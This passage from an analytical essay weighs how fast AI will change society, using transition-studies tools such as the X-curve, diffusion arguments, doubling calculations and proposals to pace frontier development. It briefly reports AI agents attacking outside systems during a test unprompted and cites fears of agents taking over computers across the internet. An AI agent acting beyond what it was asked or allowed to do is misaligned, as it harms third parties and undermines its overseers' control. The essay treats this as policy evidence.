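The group also doubts that learning to act in the real world has to take decades. Some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours at the wheel. If AI learned from examples as efficiently as people do, it would need much less road testing.

The doctors are good evidence that people can adopt AI without their employer's permission. They are weaker evidence of deep change, because a doctor who checks a treatment plan with a chatbot still works in the same hospital, with the same staff and legal responsibility. The driving example is more persuasive, though regulators would still want evidence about rare accidents, which a short test cannot provide.

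The two groups later agreed in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2025) that AI would remain a normal technology until "strong AGI". They defined this as systems that can do virtually everything people can do, at least as well as the best humans, and faster and cheaper. They also agreed that the world would not be normal if companies built and deployed such systems within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a laboratory can build them without a long period of learning from real use.

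Both groups underestimated AI's progress in at least one respect. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but within a year AI systems were proving famous conjectures. Their forecast about benchmarks was more accurate. They thought models might match or beat people on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 while people still did most jobs. By late 2026, models had done so on several of those benchmarks, and there was no mass unemployment.

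### Faster shocks and a slower frontier

*The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (Gabe and Shimi, 2026) argues that every new technology brings a shock because harmful uses are easier to find than helpful ones, and that laws, treaties and customs gradually absorb the shock. Nuclear weapons, for example, preceded civilian nuclear power by about a decade, but no country has used them in war since 1945. Gabe and Shimi argue that shocks now arrive faster while the institutions that used to absorb them have become weaker and more rigid, a problem they think began before AI.

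Suppose a society needs ten years to absorb each shock. If shocks arrive every 20 years, people have ten calm years in between, but if they arrive every five years, people are always dealing with two at once, even if their institutions work as well as before.

The model adds something the single-technology cases cannot, but its evidence is selective. Armies paid for the first large nuclear projects, so it is unsurprising that weapons came first. By contrast, hybrid corn and Dutch gas were useful from the start. The historical cases also offer little evidence that institutions have become slower. Governments took 50 to 70 years to deal with the worst harms of factories, cars and gas extraction, which suggests they have always been slow.

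If institutions cannot speed up enough, AI companies could slow down. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compared politics to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities and gave two reasons. AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems during a test without anyone asking them to.

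Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would otherwise get in the way.
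3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while allowing for the difficulty of checking compliance.

The plan would slow development without stopping it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent making AI safer could greatly reduce the danger. It would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology. Leaders of other large AI companies soon backed the call for a slowdown (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. It rejected a complete pause because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

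Pacing has one advantage over earlier calls to slow down, because researchers can now study real failures by capable agents. But the companies asking for limits would also benefit from them. Amodei says openly that coordination would let leading developers do safety work without losing their commercial advantage. Independent evaluators are therefore essential, because without them outsiders could not tell whether a company had slowed down or merely said so.

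### How many doublings pass before a rule

A simple calculation shows why both sides can find support in the figures:

Doublings before a rule = institutional lag / doubling time of capability

The institutional lag for generative AI was about three years, measured up to China's rules for chatbots. The table shows how much different measures would grow in that time. Three of the growth rates come from MacAskill and Moorhouse. The two for TasteVal, the test of AI's skill at choosing research experiments, come from Jaffe and Sherburn.

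| Measure | Doubling time | Doublings in three years | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research effort | 2.6 months | 14 | About 15,600-fold |
| Efficiency in choosing experiments, TasteVal | 3 months | 12 | About 4,100-fold |
| Computing used to train leading models | 5.5 months | 6.5 | About 90-fold |
| Length of machine-learning tasks that AI can complete | 7 months | 5 | About 35-fold |
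| Quality of final results, TasteVal | 14.6 months | 2.5 | About 5.5-fold |

The two TasteVal rows come from the same experiment, yet one gives almost five times as many doublings as the other. The faster trend is too recent to show whether it can last three years. Training compute is a resource used to build a model, not a measure of what the model can do.

The result also depends on which rule is chosen. The European Union's main rules for high-risk AI are due in December 2027, more than seven years after GPT-3 went on sale. At the rate in the table, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double 12 times in seven years.

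Older technologies give equally mixed results. Between 1760 and 1830, Britain's installed steam power doubled five times, but the yearly cost of a steam horsepower did not halve. American car registrations doubled about 12 times between 1900 and 1950, before Congress set any safety standards for car design. So many people can be harmed during a dozen doublings, but the doublings do not prove that society has lost control.

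Doubling AI's performance on a test also may not double its effect on society, because the effect depends on which work still has to wait for people. Suppose a hospital takes ten weeks to introduce a new procedure. Four of those weeks go to analysis and writing, which AI can do, and the other six go to training staff and getting approval. Doubling AI's speed cuts the total to eight weeks, a second doubling cuts it to seven, and a third to six and a half. Further doublings can't bring it below six. But if AI learned to do the rest of the work too, each doubling would halve the total time.

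The calculation also shows how the proposals for coping with AI could work together. If rules lag by three years and capability doubles every three months, it doubles 12 times before a rule is in place. Slowing the doubling time to six months or halving the lag would reduce this to six doublings, and doing both would reduce it to three.

### Can AI do the work of adoption?

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) suggests watching whether labour markets, education and law adapt to AI within years or are overwhelmed within months. This is a sensible starting point, but both can happen at once, so narrower questions are easier to answer. In 2026, for example, a computer science conference rewrote its rules within weeks, while supervisors in the same field struggled to find suitable problems for doctoral students.

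One question is whether AI agents can do the work of adoption themselves. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI agent can write software, move data out of old systems and teach people to use new ones. The AI 2027 group argues that AI is easy to fit into existing work because people can consult it much as a lawyer consults an assistant. The table applies this idea to the main speed limits that Narayanan listed in slides for the World Bank.

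| Speed limit | What an AI agent could do | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a capable model into a reliable product | Write and test much of the software | Finding rare failures in real use |
| Users' learning | Guide people in ordinary language | Learning when to distrust the result |
| Safety | Run simulations and analyse records | Trials on patients and real roads |
| Organisational change | Draft procedures and connect computer systems | Agreeing on new roles and responsibilities |
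| Laws and norms | Draft rules and summarise comments | Votes, court cases and public trust |

Agents look most useful near the top of the table. Narayanan and Kapoor note that American air traffic control still depends on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Better software alone would not settle who should pay for the replacement or how to switch over safely. In 2025 OpenAI was sending its own engineers to help customers such as the machinery maker John Deere, so even a leading AI company still needed people to put its products to use.

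Kapoor and colleagues are testing a related ability by asking agents to conduct open-ended research. In their first results, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced. Research differs from adoption, but both involve long, messy tasks without an automatic score.

The best evidence would come from comparing similar companies that introduce the same system, some using AI agents to carry out the change and others not. Researchers could measure how long each company takes to retire its old system, how many hours its staff spend on the change, and how many serious errors occur a year later. If agents cut the time from years to months without more errors, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about adoption would be much weaker. If agents only produced software faster and reorganisation took as long as before, reorganisation would still limit the speed of change, as it did when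 factories adopted electricity.

### Large effects without wide adoption

Diffusion models are based on the number of users because most technologies need many users to change a society. A single power loom, for example, could not ruin the weavers. The AI 2027 group thinks adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces would be enough for AI to do so. AI companies face little regulation and are good at using their own products, so they could speed up AI research even if most other businesses changed slowly.

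Attackers also do not have to wait for anyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Amodei acknowledges that the economic damage was minimal, but fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People have also used AI agents in attacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that such attacks had risen markedly since September, but that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

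The Hugging Face attack is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, because the agents were still being tested and no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly reply that the limited damage supports their emphasis on resilience, the ability of people and systems to withstand harm and recover. But resilience has to be in place before a severe attack, so it can't depend on the slow learning that helped societies adapt to cars and factories.

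The historical pattern is weakest here. Amodei's forecast may still be wrong, because defenders can use AI too. Investigators should compare the damage from each serious attack with the number of people and AI agents behind it, and check whether known precautions would have stopped it. If a few attackers caused growing losses even among well-protected organisations, the share of businesses using AI would be a poor guide to its effects. If basic precautions kept stopping most attacks, how quickly people adopted them would matter more than how quickly AI improved.

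### Faster institutions

MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to start building AI tools for decision-making before the need is urgent. These tools could search for early signs of harm, compare possible rules and help opposing groups agree. AI 2027 predicts that AI companies with superintelligence will use their influence to get bureaucracies to cut red tape. That could speed up decisions, but it would also let companies weaken the rules that apply to them.

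AI can shorten only part of the institutional lag. Suppose a rule takes 12 months to research and draft, then another 24 to negotiate, vote on and prepare to enforce. If AI cuts the research and drafting to one month, the rule still takes 25 months. If capability doubles every three months, it would double about eight times before the rule took effect, instead of 12.

Some of the remaining delay is deliberate. In 2020 American regulators met to consider Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Federal rules normally required them to announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. AI could have helped them read the data sooner but would not have shortened the notice period. Notice periods let outsiders object, which matters more when officials rely on tools they do not fully understand. Lobbyists can also use AI, and might send regulators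 far more material than before.

Governments could test the tools on small decisions first. One group of licensing offices could use AI to review applications while similar offices worked as usual. Evaluators would compare how long decisions took, how often courts overturned them, and how quickly officials noticed harm from what they had approved. The tools would succeed only if they shortened the time between the first evidence of harm and an enforced response, without increasing the number of bad decisions.

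## Where the X-curve fits AI and where it does not

Nobody seems to have published an X-curve of AI, and the closest work is only loosely related. *Transitie processen & stopkunde* applies the curve to renewal in government, where people often focus on improving processes and pay too little attention to what is broken down. Boehnert and Alexander's *Transition Templates* maps how the AI and digital sector might cut its carbon emissions and considers what it should scale back, but uses a different diagram. This section therefore assesses how well the curve's assumptions match AI's record up to late 2026.

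### The old regime and the newcomer

An X-curve starts at the upper left with a stable regime that few people contest. AI as a whole doesn't compete with a single regime, but with parts of programming, customer service, teaching and medicine, and some of these fields were in trouble before it arrived. Even mathematics, where people broadly agreed on how to judge work, was short of referees in 2025.

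The X-curve does not have to start from a stable system. Wesche and Hendriks write that researchers could identify stable regimes when the field was young, but that breakdown and destabilisation now need more attention. A group can therefore start drawing partway along the curve, but it then has to work out how weak the old system was before AI, or it will blame AI for a decline that began earlier. Overcrowding in their trade had hurt handloom weavers before power looms did, and rising interest rates may have hurt young programmers.

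The X-curve's rising line is supposed to start in a niche at the margins of the system, but AI comes from some of the richest companies in the world. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* found that a few large technology firms dominate the supply of AI, and that their own use of it in search, payments and social media drove much of its progress.

But a company can be an incumbent in one field and a newcomer in another. Shell and Esso were already major oil companies when they brought natural gas to Dutch kitchens. The University of Sussex's *Phasing-out Big Oil, Phasing-in Big Tech?* describes a similar move by technology firms, which are entering energy systems through data and algorithms.

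The starting point on the diagram still holds despite this objection, but the usual advice does not. Transition managers protect weak alternatives and introduce their backers to one another. A company that can pay for its own data centres does not need protection, and government protection might only increase its market power. Protection would be more useful to people trying other ways of using AI, such as nurses testing a scheduling tool they control.

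### A shared destination and a single field

Workshop participants usually begin by describing the future they want. Dutch energy planners have a broad target, a carbon-neutral system by 2050, but there is no comparable target for AI. Some companies want to build systems that can do almost everything people can do, but many people would see that as a danger.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) discusses scenarios in which people gradually lose influence over key social systems as AI outperforms experts in many connected fields. It criticises these scenarios for assuming that technical progress continues unhindered, with too little attention to how society responds. If people did lose influence in this way, the X-curve would still have a rising line, as it does for any other transition.

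A group can avoid some of this disagreement by setting a goal to meet a need instead of a goal to use a technology. A hospital might decide that every patient should get a correct diagnosis within a week, and that a named person should answer for mistakes, whatever mix of doctors and software does the work. This is harder for a whole country, where people disagree about how much authority, if any, AI should have.

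The curve also covers one field at a time. *Deep Transitions* (2025) criticizes traditional transition studies in general for focusing on single systems over a few decades. Covering only one field matters most for workers who need jobs in another. With ten trades of 100 workers each, if one sheds ten workers, each of the others has to take on only about one. But if all ten shed ten workers, 100 people need jobs that none of these trades is offering, even though ten separate X-curves could each make the change look manageable.

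Researchers are aware of the gap. Geels's 2026 chapter on the multi-level perspective lists interaction between several systems among the field's current research topics. In the meantime, groups could write on each curve where they expect displaced workers to go. Comparing the curves would then show whether, for example, programmers, translators and call-centre staff are all expected to become care workers.

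### A system that settles

On the X-curve, the new system eventually stabilises, but AI models change too fast for anyone to build lasting rules around what a particular model can do, as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores during 2026 showed. Hansen (2026), in *The deepest challenge is institutional*, argues that many institutions were built for a slower pace. The Dutch politician Dassen goes further in *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, saying that AI is developing orders of magnitude faster than democratic control, law and institutions. That claim is hard to check, because there is no common unit for measuring how fast test scores and laws change.

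However, stabilisation involves rules and habits that can last while the technology improves. Drivers and pedestrians kept roughly the same division of the street between 1925 and 1960, while cars changed a great deal. STOC's requirement that authors explain their papers would still make sense with a better model, whereas a list of proofs that AI cannot find would soon be useless. Rules tied to a purpose are therefore more likely to last. They could still fail if a new model removed the purpose, for example by explaining proofs so well that nobody needed the author's explanation.

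### Chaos as an opening

Some transition scholars welcome chaos. In slides for a talk in Brussels, Rotmans (2023) calls it a condition for real change and points to the 19th century, when people founded unions and housing associations and governments passed laws to protect the vulnerable. The British case supports this only in part, because most handloom weavers lost their livelihoods long before they could benefit from the reforms.

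The argument also assumes that a society can recover and learn. A computer attack that shut down hospitals for a week would kill patients, and no later reform could undo that. Slower changes can be hard to undo too. If a company dismisses its experienced staff and scraps the software they used, it can't easily go back if the AI system works poorly. Krueger and colleagues describe a similar effect called hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its earlier state just because the original pressure has gone. They attribute it to sunk costs, habits and entrenched politics. Hysteresis has so far mostly protected old regimes, but it would also protect an AI regime.

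Small, contained failures, by contrast, led California to restrict Waymo's cars and OpenAI to change its training arrangements. This suggests that disruption can help reform if the harm is limited and someone has the power to respond. Wesche and Hendriks ask how societies could avoid a breakdown that does more harm than good.

### Who acts

The people on an X-curve are civil servants, activists, entrepreneurs, scientists and citizens, but AI agents can now act as well. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) notes that agents are becoming users of new products, and that methods for learning what human customers want may not work on them.

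The fact that agents work for people and companies is a good reason to hold humans responsible, but a weaker reason to leave agents out of a workshop, because agents can also affect how change happens. An S-curve rises gradually partly because people decide at different times, often after watching their neighbours. If 10,000 offices let agents choose their software, and all the agents ran on the same model, one update to that model could make every office switch on the same day. A map of what people intend would also have missed the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone asking them to.

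### What the diagram is good for

The X-curve's main strength is the falling line, because most discussion of AI is about what people might gain. Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects AI to take over tasks bit by bit, hollowing out jobs before they disappear. Layoff figures would miss these early losses. Filling in the falling line gives a group a reason to record them, including the loss of simple assignments from which beginners used to learn. Carnegie Endowment wants the European Union to reserve money in its 2028–2034 budget for workers affected by AI, and a list of these losses could help decide how to spend it.

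The curve also lets people show their different views of the same change on one diagram. For example, a law firm might use AI to draft contracts. A partner places this under optimisation because the firm does the same work more cheaply. A client who now drafts contracts without the firm calls it experimentation, and a trainee calls it breakdown because trainees learned by drafting. All three can be right, but a survey that recorded only "this firm uses AI" would hide their disagreement.

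The firm would then have to decide what to stop and what to keep. It might let AI draft routine leases but have trainees write one contract a week themselves. Boehnert and Alexander raise the same question for the whole digital sector. Their suggestions include slowing the growth of data centres, making hardware last longer and enforcing a right to repair devices. They describe this as work in progress, and it does not show who could make companies agree to these changes.

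### Why it cannot forecast

Two managers might agree that AI in their company has reached the X-curve's acceleration phase, while one expects the change to take three years and the other thirty. This vagueness about timing is useful in a workshop, because they can discuss what is happening without first agreeing on dates. But the X-curve doesn't help them set a training budget, which depends on how quickly the change will happen.

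An X-curve without dates cannot be proved wrong in the way a dated S-curve can, for example when a tool reaches only 30% of offices by the year it was predicted to reach 90%. Silvestri, Diercks and Matti recommend the X-curve for understanding systems, setting priorities, supporting decisions and managing learning, but do not mention forecasting. The multi-level perspective has the same limit because, as Krueger and colleagues point out, it relies on metaphor and case studies and lacks formal models that could predict when a new regime will overtake an old one.

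DRIFT's range of 25 to 50 years comes from slower technologies. If it applied to AI, counting from the first sale of GPT-3 in 2020, the new system would settle between 2045 and 2070. But using the range assumes that AI's transition will take as long as the earlier ones, which is the question in dispute.

### Transformation or transition

Other researchers in the same tradition have addressed some of these gaps. Anne Fleur van Veenstra of the Dutch research organisation TNO starts with the lack of a destination. *Digitalisation as a transition requires a different way of looking at things* (Van Veenstra, 2024) calls digitalisation a transformation, a profound change in how people work and organise, with good and bad consequences. It defines a transition as a change that aims at a desired future. Such a change needs a vision, a phase-out of the current system, changes in behaviour, and new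 laws and ways of enforcing them.

In early 2024, Van Veenstra found some signs of a transition. Dutch schools were banning phones from lessons, officials had to analyse risks before using generative AI, and the EU's AI Act was almost finished. But Van Veenstra judged these measures too fragmented to amount to a transition. That judgement largely holds in late 2026. The AI Act is now law, but lawmakers have postponed its main rules for high-risk uses, and no government has a general plan for what AI should replace.

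The distinction is useful as long as readers don't take it to mean that nobody steers a transformation. American pedestrians experienced the car as something that happened to them, while motor clubs and manufacturers worked hard to get the streets they wanted. AI companies also have visions of the future and plans for achieving them. Van Veenstra's four elements therefore work best when we also ask who chose each one and who had a say.

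### A regime whose parts move at different speeds

Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, addresses the problem of covering one sector at a time. Herrera treats AI as an emerging regime that stretches across the economy and links four things:

F → I → C → P

Finance (F) pays for infrastructure (I) such as chips and data centres. Infrastructure makes capability (C) possible, and capability may lead to productivity (P), by which Herrera means economic, organisational or public value. The chain also feeds back into finance, because investors put in money today based on the productivity they expect later.

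Suppose a company borrows money for a data centre because it expects customers to save $100 million a year and pay it part of the savings. The AI works as promised, but the customers reorganise slowly and save only $20 million, so the company may be unable to repay its loan. Herrera calls such mismatches structural misalignments and describes five. The table sets them beside evidence from 2026, a comparison Herrera does not make.

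| Link | What can go wrong, according to Herrera | Evidence on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finance and infrastructure | Building depends on uncertain returns | Goldman Sachs expects over $1 trillion of AI investment in 2026, but only 37% of companies in McKinsey's survey saw any effect on profit |
| Infrastructure and capability | A few owners control access | A few large technology firms dominate the supply of AI |
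| Capability and productivity | Organisations adapt too slowly | AI proved famous conjectures but met Epoch's employee standard on no task |
| Productivity and society | Gains reach people unevenly | Employment of young workers in exposed jobs fell 19% behind that of their peers |
| Governance and the rest | Rules arrive after the system has hardened | The EU moved its main high-risk rules to December 2027 |

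Herrera also warns against treating governance as the last step. On the X-curve, institutionalisation comes near the end of the rising line, which could encourage officials to wait. The Dutch gas case supports this warning because the agreements on ownership and prices were in place before most homes were converted.

Herrera's framework has its own weaknesses. Its propositions are conceptual and, as Herrera acknowledges, untested. They also set no threshold for how far capability can run ahead of productivity before the gap is dangerous. Some gap is normal. American factories, for example, waited decades for large gains from electric motors. Herrera's diagram also has no falling line, so it can show that benefits are uneven but does not prompt anyone to list what is ending.

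### AI inside a longer digital history

Deep transitions research covers much longer periods. It studies rules that spread across many systems, such as the preference for large-scale, standardised production in areas from food to housing. A set of such rules that fit together is called a meta-regime. *Emergence, consolidation and dominance of meta-regimes* traces the meta-regime behind mass production from 1765 to 1972.

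Johnstone, Kanger and Schot apply the idea to digital technology in *Deep transitions and the evolution of the digital meta-regime* (2026). They argue that a digital meta-regime has consolidated since the invention of the microprocessor, that this wave of growth has reached maturity, and that sustainability had little influence on its direction. Transformative Investment's *From 60s counterculture to the end of privacy in the noughties* (2026) uses their history to question the "twin transition", the hope in EU policy circles that digital technology will also make the economy greener.

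If they are right, the old regime on an AI curve should include the digital economy. App stores, cloud computing and a few dominant platforms already existed when chatbots arrived. AI could then count as optimisation, because it strengthens that system, even while it destabilises law firms and universities.

FreedomLab's *Deep Transitions* finds the theory's account of the first deep transition convincing but is less sure that the next one will follow the path the theory outlines. Wars, disasters and competition between rules could change its course.

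### A new revolution or the computer one?

Deep transitions research builds partly on the economist Carlota Perez's theory of long waves. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Perez counts five technological revolutions, beginning with the opening of Arkwright's mill at Cromford in 1771. The fourth began with the Model T in 1908 and the fifth with Intel's microprocessor in 1971. Each starts with an installation period, in which investors pour money into new industries and infrastructure until speculation ends in a crash. In the deployment period that follows, institutions adapt and the benefits spread more widely.

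Perez has described AI as a major advance within the computer revolution. *Digital technology and social change* also treats AI as part of the digital wave. In notes on Perez's book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, Gervet instead treats AI as a separate revolution that began with the deep learning breakthrough in 2012. Gervet argues that the computer age has matured because more than five billion people have a smartphone or computer with internet access.

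If technological revolutions last 40 to 60 years, the computer revolution should end between 2011 and 2031, and AI, if it is part of that revolution, is helping to complete it. If AI is instead a separate revolution that began in 2012, it would last until between 2052 and 2072, and its crash and most of its institutional reforms would probably still be to come.

AI's dependence on chips, data centres and the internet supports Perez's view that it is not a new revolution. It does not settle the matter, because electricity also relied on older technology at first, when motors turned shafts and belts left over from steam. A better sign of a new revolution would be a lasting change in how most organisations work. *What Capital After Labor?* (2026) forecasts one such change, in which AI pushes companies from accounting for staff by their time, a habit from industrial work, towards accounting for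 output. The share of South Korean companies using AI rose from about 8% in 2018 to 28% in 2024, but that does not show that they have changed their accounting.

Five revolutions are also too few to establish a timetable, especially since historians chose their starting dates in hindsight. An X-curve of AI should therefore show the computer systems that AI builds on, whichever revolution AI turns out to belong to.

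### Four amendments

The X-curve would be more useful for AI with four changes:

1. **Dated axes.** The bottom axis shows years or months, and the side axis shows something people can count. Predictions get a date, so they can fail.
2. **A line for capability.** *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and from the start of its effects on society. It warns that the gaps between these stages may not be as long as they were for earlier technologies. A separate line would show the gap without assuming its length.
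3. **Repeated curves.** Each time, the group lists a few tasks that AI cannot yet do. When AI does one of them, the group draws a new curve and keeps the old one for comparison.
4. **A marker for irreversible harm.** This goes wherever people could not repair the damage or return to the old arrangement within, say, ten years. Nobody should go past it on the assumption that mistakes will be corrected later.

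Theoretical computer science and mathematics in 2026 are a good test of the X-curve, because events came quickly and most have dates. The table shows what three successive curves might have contained.

| | January 2026 | Late September 2026 | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Student contest problems | A solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
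| Building up | Automated feedback for authors | STOC's new rules | STOC's rules in use; a proposal to judge new hires on three recent papers |
| Breaking down | Too few willing referees | Paper counts as a sign of ability | Thesis problems that a student can expect to solve before AI does |
| Possible irreversible harm | None obvious | None obvious | Too few young experts to teach the next generation |

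In January, a group listing what AI could not do would probably have included disproving a famous conjecture. An OpenAI model did that in May, so the group would have drawn a new curve about four months before STOC published its rules. The right trigger is easy to choose in hindsight, so a real group should write its list in advance.

The vertical axis is harder to measure. The rising line could show the share of accepted STOC papers in which authors disclose that AI supplied a main idea. STOC could publish the first figure after it announces its decisions in February 2027. The falling line could show the share of departments that still hire mainly by number of papers, but nobody seems to have counted them, so it would be better to leave that line out than to sketch a smooth decline.

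The last row deserves the most care. STOC can drop a bad rule after a year, but a specialist takes about ten years to train, and a field that stops training people will eventually have nobody left who can teach. Departments could agree on a warning sign, such as the number of new doctoral students in theory staying below half its 2025 level for three years. They would then have to fund places or change thesis requirements before that happened.

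These additions would make the diagram harder to use, and some medical staff in the Dutch pregnancy project already found the simple version too abstract. A capability line could also bring back the focus on new technology that the X-curve was supposed to correct. A facilitator could reduce that risk by asking the group to fill in the falling line first and the capability line last.
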